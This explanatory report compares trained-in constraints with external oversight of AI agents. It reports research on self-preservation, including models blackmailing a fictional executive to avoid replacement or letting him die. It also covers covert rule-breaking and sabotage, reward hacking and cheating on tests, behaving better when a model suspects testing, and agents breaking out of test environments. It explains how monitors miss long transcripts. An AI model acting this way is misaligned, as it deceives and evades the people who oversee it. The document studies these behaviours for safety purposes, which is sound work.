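# Trained-in constraints and external oversight: how well each keeps deployed AI systems within their developers' intentions

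## The two kinds of safeguard and how their effectiveness is measured

A large language model is an AI system that has learned to write text from vast amounts of existing text. Companies now connect these models to tools that let them run code, browse the web or change files over many steps. A model that works this way is called an agent, and the software that gives it instructions and carries out its actions is called its harness. An agent can delete a database or send a private file to a stranger, so its developer needs ways to keep it within intended limits.

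Developers rely on two kinds of safeguard. A trained-in constraint is a limit on behaviour that the model has learned in training. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present wherever the model runs. External oversight is everything outside the model that limits, watches, blocks or reviews what the model does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plan on the same division. Under this plan, training is meant to produce a model that pursues the intended goals, and security measures around the model are meant to limit the damage if training fails to do so.

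A learned refusal works even where nobody is watching, but researchers cannot yet read a model's weights well enough to certify how the model will behave, and someone who steals the weights can often train the refusal away. An external control works on any model, but only where someone has installed it.

### What counts as acting against developers' intentions

An AI system acts against its developers' intentions when it does something they did not want, whether or not anyone is harmed. Wiping a customer's database and cheating on a test both count. Such behavior can have three causes.

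A model may pursue a goal by forbidden means. For example, an agent told to make a failing program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any case where the reason for the harmful output lies somewhere in the model or its training, even if the model could never put that reason into words. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, uses "misalignment" for any divergence from what developers or users intended, so a chatbot that suggests walking to a car wash is also misaligned. The narrower definition is more useful for judging safeguards because it separates mistakes that better information would fix, like the car-wash answer, from cases where an agent knew the rule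 and broke it.

An outsider may manipulate the model. Sometimes the outsider is a user who talks the model into helping with a crime, which Shah and colleagues call misuse. An attacker who never speaks to the model can also manipulate it through prompt injection, which *GreyZone* (2026) describes as planting instructions in messages, documents or tool responses that the agent will read while working.

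Or the model may simply make a mistake. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

Incident records often don't show why an agent acted as it did. An agent that deleted a database may have misread its instructions, or it may have chosen deletion as the quickest way to clear an error. The difference matters a great deal to the people who train the model, because they would address a forbidden shortcut by changing what training rewards and a mistake by making the model more capable or better informed. It hardly matters for a permission check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, starts from the premise that limits on an agent's actions should hold whether an attacker, an error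 or a misaligned objective prompted the action.

In this report, deployment includes use inside the developer's company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. They point out that such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal agent may read the company's private code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

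Several of the best-documented incidents happened in tests without production safeguards, meaning the prompts, classifiers and review systems that a company applies to the products its customers use. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of security tests and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had left the production safeguards off to measure the models' full capability. Such an incident is good evidence about the model and the test environment, but weak evidence about the product that customers use.

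### How developers train a constraint into a model

Suppose a developer wants an agent to ask before it deletes anything it cannot restore. The developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has no such rule. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately.

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example conversations where an assistant asks first and trains the model to produce similar answers. InstructGPT, an early model of this type, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers. Later models often learn from millions, some of them machine-written.

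Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also train a model for situations that nobody wrote a demonstration for. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer that asks before deleting would score higher than one that deletes at once. But the model learns whatever scores well, and when that differs from what the developer wants, the result can be reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

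AI judgements can replace many human ones. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) outlines Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles and a model uses them to revise answers and judge which answers are better. Those judgements are used to train a preference model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

A model can also learn to reason from the written rules when it answers, which is the aim of deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the steps. A strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results, and the developer trains a model on the requests, reasoning and answers that pass the filter. In the deletion example, the training data would show a model working out that the files have no backup, that the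 policy restricts irreversible actions, and that it should therefore ask.

The written principles are now long, public documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It includes a few "hard constraints" that Claude should never breach, and otherwise explains the reasons behind the conduct Anthropic wants, on the theory that a model that has learned the reasons will apply them better in unfamiliar situations. Claude uses the document to generate training material, including conversations, answers and rankings of answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the theory. It reports that demonstrations of good behaviour alone were often insufficient, and that answers explaining the choice, or documents describing Claude's constitution, worked better. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models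 and chose most of the evaluations itself.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. At its centre is a chain of command, a ranking that decides which instruction the model should follow when those of OpenAI, of the developer building on the model and of the user conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully follow it:

- Training may lag behind the latest version of the document.
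- Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts it.
- No training process covers every situation that turns up in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Only the first of these goes away with time. Because the other three persist, a trained-in constraint is best thought of as a tendency whose failure rate has to be measured.

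### The layers outside the model

The outermost external safeguard on an agent is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems, together with the network rules that decide what it may connect to. A sandbox with no connections is the easiest to defend, but many tasks need software packages or web pages, and every connection opened for them must be guarded. OpenAI now places its high-risk research workloads behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that the failure of one does not expose everything beyond it.

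Under the principle of least privilege, a component should hold only the permissions its task requires. Researchers disagree somewhat about how well this suits agents. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more specialised work than human employees, which would let developers tailor their access closely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the principle is harder to apply to agents. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed job, but an agent's job is described in ordinary language and changes during the conversation, so a person or program has to translate it into exact permissions each time.

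The next safeguards check an action before it takes effect. The guiding principle is complete mediation, which requires every request that crosses the security boundary to pass a check against the policy. Some checks apply fixed rules, and others use a classifier, a model trained to sort inputs, outputs or actions into allowed and disallowed. OpenAI runs classifiers that can block dangerous security requests before they reach the main model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. Asking the user is a weaker safeguard because people approve prompts they have not understood.

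Offline monitoring means reviewing an agent's records after it has acted. The monitor is a program, often another model, that reads the agent's actions or its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts) and flags whatever looks suspicious. Because reading everything closely takes a lot of compute, Shah and colleagues propose that a monitor that needs less compute read all the records and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable one. They also advise caution about training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Such training may therefore make the monitor less effective.

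The last layer is human response. A flag has no effect until a person or an automatic rule stops the activity. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. If the staff on call for the most serious alerts cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Both time limits are targets, not measured response times.

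All of these layers depend on the policies they enforce. Even a control that enforces its policy perfectly can allow something the developer would have forbidden if they had thought of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats whether a policy captures what people meant as an open research problem.

### System prompts, between the two

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request. It works only if the model follows it, which the model learns to do in training. It resembles external oversight because it lies outside the weights and the developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, but it cannot stop the model from doing anything by itself.

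Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above text from a web page or tool. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) stresses that this ranking is an aim of training and that nothing in the model's architecture guarantees it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations of commercial models in which the ranking proved brittle. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that enforcement is possible only at what it calls the execution boundary, the point where a model's decision to act becomes an event in the world. A prompt acts before that point, on the decision itself.

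In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested how much instructions in the prompt reduce cheating. They gave 22 models the same 23 security puzzles, each of which requires finding a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program. The models had web access, so they could also look up published solutions or search the test machinery for the answer. They attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no instruction about cheating, 18.6% with an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and 8.5% with a sterner version that listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure.

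That is a large effect for a few sentences of text, but it was incomplete. Under the sternest prompt, eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test machinery. Nor did every model cheat less with each stricter prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 30% of tasks with no instruction, 70% with the mild one and none with the stern one, though such figures are noisy with only 23 tasks per model. The 33.0% measures conduct that the testers did not want but had not forbidden, so only the two lower figures measure disobedience.

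### The measures

The basic measure of a trained-in constraint is the rate of bad attempts, meaning the share of sessions or tasks in which the model tries to do something it should not, whether or not it succeeds. This rate depends heavily on how attempts are defined and counted. Earlier audits of the puzzles that Kouremetis and colleagues studied found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records examined. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference between those rates and their own partly to their wider definition of cheating and their inclusion of failed attempts, and partly to anti-cheating instructions that other testers may already have used.

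Some developers measure compliance instead. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each built around one clause of the Model Spec, and used another model to grade the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts were everyday text requests, without trick questions or agentic tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an agent with tools will break a rule.

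Rare behaviour is hard to measure. If a model misbehaves in 1 session out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions will contain no misbehaviour about nine times in ten. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 sessions with no misbehaviour.

The two main measures of a monitor are recall, the share of bad actions it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. Recall is harder to establish because it requires knowing about the bad actions the monitor missed. One solution is what Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation, in which a team prompts or retrains a model to attempt harm and observes how far it gets. Another is to check the monitor by other means. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred records by hand and found that their AI judge missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages,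 so they added a pattern-matching program and human review. These misses matter because agents do most of their work in long sessions.

A false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. Agents in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues made about 56 tool calls per task. If each call independently had a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, more than 5% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false flag.

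The last two measures are the delay before detection and the time it then takes to stop the activity. In the Hugging Face case, the agents compromised the platform's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first containment measures the next day, but this quick response would have been far more useful a week earlier.

### A worked example

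When bad sessions are rare, a monitor with high recall and a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a company's agents run 10 million sessions and 1 in 10,000 is bad, there are 1,000 bad sessions. A monitor with 90% recall catches 900 of them and misses 100. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the nearly 10 million harmless sessions, so only about 8% of its roughly 10,900 flags are real. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 900 hours.

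If *p* is the share of sessions that are bad, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then the share of flagged sessions that are bad is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is much smaller than *f*, most flags are false alarms.

The table shows what happens when the company changes one thing at a time.

| | Bad sessions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
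|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| Training halves the bad sessions | 500 | 450 | 50 | about 10,000 | 4% |
| Recall rises to 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Better training and better recall each reduce the number of bad sessions the monitor misses to 50. If the monitor blocks actions before they happen, the two improvements are equally good, because 50 bad sessions get through either way. If it reads the records afterwards, the company with the better monitor still has 1,000 bad sessions and learns of 950 of them, while the company with the better-trained model has 500.

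Better training also makes the monitor look worse, because the share of flags that are real falls from 8% to 4% even though the monitor hasn't changed. Reviewers who find only one real case in every 23 flags may start dismissing flags without checking them properly. Lowering the false positive rate would help reviewers most, but the monitor would still miss the same 100 sessions.

The arithmetic assumes that training removes obvious and well-hidden misbehaviour in equal proportion. If it removed only sessions that the monitor would have caught, the monitor would still miss 100 of the remaining 500, and its recall would fall from 90% to 80%.

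## Training models not to act covertly: OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported an attempt to train two models not to deceive. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that the training cut covert behaviour about thirtyfold in tests. Some covert behaviour remained, and the trained models remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

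The researchers' larger worry was scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Scheming is hard to train against because a model that has stopped scheming can give the same test answers as one that has learned to hide it better. Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), said in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that current models do not yet hold coherent goals across many situations, so the team measured something simpler, covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as the "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". For example, an agent that breaks a rule and omits the breach from its report has acted covertly, whatever its long-term goals.

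### How the training worked

The team started with o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI's customers were already using. Both had been through OpenAI's ordinary safety training, so any covert behaviour the team found in tests had persisted despite that training. The team then gave the models a further round of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason from written rules.

The rules filled a page at most. The first banned covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to report any breach, to treat doubtful cases as breaches, and to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The rules also allowed no exceptions for unfamiliar situations or for reasons such as serving a greater good.

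The researchers then gave the models practice scenarios, each with a task the model could finish only by breaking a rule. Before the extra training, the models often broke the rule and hid it. The researchers wanted them to decline and explain why. Because a model could score perfectly on these scenarios by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical ones that could be solved honestly, where the right response was to do the task.

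The training followed the usual deliberative alignment procedure. The model attempted the scenarios with the rules in its prompt, and the team kept only the runs in which it acted openly and reasoned from the rules. The team then fine-tuned the model on those runs with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall them unaided. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on similar scenarios, rewarding the model for its actions but not its reasoning, so that it would not learn to write reasoning just to please the grader. Hobbhahn acknowledged that selecting runs by their reasoning had still put some pressure on the chain of thought.

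### How far covert behaviour fell

The practice scenarios covered only one kind of misconduct, secretly breaking a rule. The tests, which different researchers built separately, covered many more, including sabotage, reward hacking, misstating facts and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. The models can't have done this by memorising answers to the practice scenarios. Their reasoning usually cited the rules, even though the rules were no longer in the prompt.

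In each environment, a particular action marked a run as covert, but a confused model could take that action by accident. So about six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged run, and they counted only those in which the model had plainly written that it meant to deceive. This rule would miss a model that had learned to deceive without writing down its intention. Hobbhahn estimated that including the less certain cases would roughly double every figure. If so, the proportional fall would be about the same on the looser count, which is some reassurance that the training did more than change what the models wrote in their reasoning.

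The remaining covert actions were hard to explain. In some runs, the model's reasoning never mentioned the rules. In others, the model cited the ban on lying and lied anyway. Very occasionally, it made up a rule, reasoning that the first principle required it to lie. The team could not always tell why a behaviour survived in one environment and disappeared in another, so it was not obvious what further training should target. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that met 10,000 situations like these would act covertly in about 40 of them. However, the researchers designed the situations to provoke covert action, so the rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

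The training had a weaker effect in a more realistic test. OpenAI has an internal set of conversations, representative of real use, that might lead a model to deceive, for example by saying it has fixed a user's code when it hasn't. In these conversations, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of only a little over half. The two sets of tests use different methods, so their figures are not directly comparable, and OpenAI said it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. But this result is the closest to what customers would encounter.

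Developers often train a model further after its safety training, which can weaken the safety training's effects. To test this, the researchers trained the anti-scheming version of o4-mini on coding with reinforcement learning, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. After this coding training, the rate of covert actions had risen from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%. The share of runs in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. In its reasoning, it more often put finishing the task ahead of being open about it.

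In another experiment, the team first trained o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 in secret, then applied the anti-scheming training. The model attempted sabotage much less often, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. Open sabotage is still misconduct, but a human reviewer or a monitor would catch it far more easily. Determined testers could still get the model to sabotage GPT-5 covertly. The experiment was also an easy version of the problem, because nobody had trained or instructed the model to resist the anti-scheming training, as a real schemer might.

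### Whether the models had learned to recognise tests

A model could have scored well in this study by learning to be honest in general or by learning to be honest whenever a situation looks like a test. A model that had learned only the latter might go back to deceiving people in real use. The researchers therefore tracked evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

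The researchers counted a run as aware only if the model wrote clearly that it might be facing a test of its alignment or honesty. By this measure, awareness rose to about 5% of runs in both o3 and o4-mini. In o3 it roughly doubled, rising by about two percentage points, while covert actions fell by more than twelve. Even if every newly aware run would otherwise have been covert, stated awareness could explain only a small part of that fall. It could explain more of the fall in o4-mini, where awareness rose by nearly five points and covert actions fell by about eight. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody knows how often these models did.

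To find out whether recognising a test changed the models' behaviour, the team edited their reasoning. They took runs in which the model had written that it was being tested, removed those remarks, and had it continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into runs that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Recognising a test therefore makes a model less likely to act covertly. The experiment doesn't show how much of the thirtyfold fall came from recognition, because it used selected runs with covert rates far above the trained models' average. A model may also still recognise a test after its remarks about it are deleted.

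Hobbhahn wrote in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the team removed every example containing remarks about being tested before fine-tuning, but the model's awareness of testing still rose. Other companies' models also show this awareness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested in 54% of Apollo's test runs, on the strictest count. When Anthropic suppressed some of the model's internal features linked to fake or suspicious material, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more.

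Training aimed only at capability can also raise this awareness. During one such part of o3's original training, stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a March 2026 follow-up on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or watching it, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. They compared o3 at the end of this capability training with the version OpenAI released after ordinary safety training.

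The results varied widely between tests. In one, where the model records readings that exceed a limit and may have an incentive to falsify them, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where the model learns that a high score will lead to an undesirable consequence such as losing some of its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether metagaming fell in the first test because the model had stopped thinking about graders or only because it had stopped writing about them.

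Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These low rates are only partly reassuring. If a model behaved well only when it thought someone was checking, they suggest that it would seldom think so in ordinary work.

### When training teaches a model to please its grader

A model can also behave well because it expects a reward for doing so. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model will act identically to one that cares about the developer's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

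The researchers, again from Apollo and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs and then observed its behaviour. They made two copies of the model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and the other copy read the reverse. Both then did the same tasks. If the first copy shows more of the behaviour than the second, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the leadership's. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised that as a test.

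The team applied this to four checkpoints, versions of o3 saved during its capability training, before any safety training. The first tests covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, with no grader involved.

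The team then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
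| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any of the documents. This version of o3 already broke most of its promises, so the documents about finishing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. The model largely stopped breaking promises once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

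Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in which they learned to tamper with the tests. On one style preference, the average pull towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. This fits Anthropic's finding, from an experiment with hackable training environments, that rewarding models for cheating can lead to other misconduct.

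It is uncertain how far the o3 result generalises, because it comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and OpenAI never released these checkpoints to customers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after the relevant training. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the model might not be reward-seeking or the invented documents might not have worked well enough. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

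If a model is reward-seeking, more safety training may not help much. The last step of the anti-scheming method rewards open conduct, and a reward-seeking model could earn that reward by learning that graders reward openness in such scenarios. It might then stop acting openly wherever it believed no grader was checking.

### Predicting which behaviours training will spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework to help developers predict which habits a training run will encourage. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking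 more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards raises scores on almost any task, whereas a trick that exploits one coding exercise works only on that exercise.

This is a problem for developers because they usually fix a constraint that is too narrow by adding more kinds of scenario to the training, so that the model learns the general rule. If the hypothesis holds, this variety could also make the model more inclined to study its graders.

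The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast of this kind in practice. It uses an equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour's spread depends on how common it is at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. If *p* is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and a steady advantage multiplies those odds by the same factor over each equal stretch of training. If a form of cheating starts in 1 answer in 1,000 and its odds double every 100 steps, it appears in about 3% of answers after 500 steps and about half after 1,000.

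Beam's developers fitted one constant on a single training run. They could then predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward schemes, using only measurements taken before reinforcement learning began. A developer could use such a forecast to correct a reward scheme before the run starts. However, the forecast covered misbehaviour that a grader had detected, and covert behaviour is the kind a grader is most likely to miss.

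## Blackmail in simulated companies and the retraining that followed, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study led by Aengus Lynch in which leading AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then changed how it trains Claude models, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the test than it seems, partly because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test.

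### The 2025 experiments

The study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. As Salib (2025) explains in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company and could read the company's archive and send messages. In one version, the system prompt gave the model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

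The leading models of mid-2025 usually threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

In another scenario, a supposed competitor asked the agent for confidential plans that would advance the agent's goal. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% to 100%, even though they faced no threat. In the most extreme scenario, the agent could cancel an emergency alert and leave Kyle to die, and on average the models did so in about 60% of runs. These results depended on the pressure in the scenarios. In control runs without the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run produced a leak.

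The researchers also tried forbidding the misconduct, for example by telling the models not to endanger human safety or not to use affairs as leverage. According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, these instructions reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it when a model faced both replacement and a threat to its mission. Instructions against cheating were also only partly effective in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues. The blackmail result is more worrying because the instructions nearly named the exact act, which developers could rarely do in a system prompt for real use.

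Lynch credited external oversight for the absence of such blackmail in real use. In comments that thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, he said that agents of the time often could read emails but not send them, needed human approval to act, or ran in sandboxes.

### Whether contrived scenarios are useful evidence

Blackmail was hard to provoke. Lynch said the team went through hundreds of prompts, adding details until harm looked like the model's only option. In the scenario, the chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the deadline was close. The researchers conceded, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that their artificial prompts placed many important facts side by side. The 96% figure therefore does not estimate how often an office email agent would blackmail someone.

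The blogger nostalgebraist called the research "deeply, offensively unserious", then rewrote the scenario to resemble real use more closely. To nostalgebraist's surprise, Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself. A system prompt line telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals seemed to matter a great deal in these versions. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without that line in the original scenario. thezvi gave more weight to the finding that prompts tuned on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked unchanged on other companies' models, which makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation.

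Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to critics that the company does not want Claude to blackmail people even in an unrealistic scenario. That is a good reason to use the test to look for exceptions, since a trained-in constraint is supposed to apply everywhere and one contrived case is enough to show that it doesn't. But his reply doesn't support reading the blackmail rates as forecasts, and CSIS reasonably treats such experiments as stress tests and early warnings.

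A milder kind of coercion has since happened outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, a harness that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. When a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

### Where the behaviour came from

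Claude Opus 4 had already been through safety training, so Anthropic needed to know why it had failed here. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so that the model fell back on patterns from its original training text. They concluded that this gap in coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which gave the model little practice at behaving well with access to somebody's email.

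Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI "as evil and interested in self-preservation". On this account, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do.

Two experiments support this account. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model had learned safe behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character. The team also trained a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, and it misbehaved less. Stories can evidently change the behaviour, but to show that stories about hostile AIs caused it, researchers would need a comparison model trained without them.

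### Why reasons worked better than examples

Anthropic first tried training on scenarios that resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing system. The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had declined to use such means. The table compares this approach with others, using the average rate of misconduct on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of one.

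| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these reasoned answers | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

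The team produced the reasoned answers by giving the model extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, much as OpenAI had removed its rules from the prompt in the anti-scheming work.

The advice data is the most informative because it looked least like the test. The user faced the dilemma, and the model only offered an opinion. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the team skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the rate before training, so the benefit came more from the quality of the answers than from the subject of the conversations.

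Kutasov and colleagues think this data worked because it taught ethical reasoning, as the theory behind the constitution predicts. An explanation that a company is entitled to replace its software, for example, gives a reason against blackmail, leaks and sabotage alike. After the advice training, the model gave such an argument in the blackmail scenario. It listed its options, called blackmail a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision. But rewriting may have improved the training answers in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The team also acknowledges that it can't fully explain several of its results.

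In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to chat-based safety exercises made misconduct fall faster, even though the exercises never required the tools. This fits the theory that the earlier training had failed to cover agents.

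### Passing a known test

Kutasov and colleagues report that neither Haiku 4.5 nor any later Claude model has blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test, and introduced its principle-based methods with Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour outside the test than the same score from a later model.

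Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiments, training on test-like scenarios lowered the blackmail rate without improving results on a broader automated assessment. Such training can leave a developer worse informed, because the test no longer detects a problem that the model still has.

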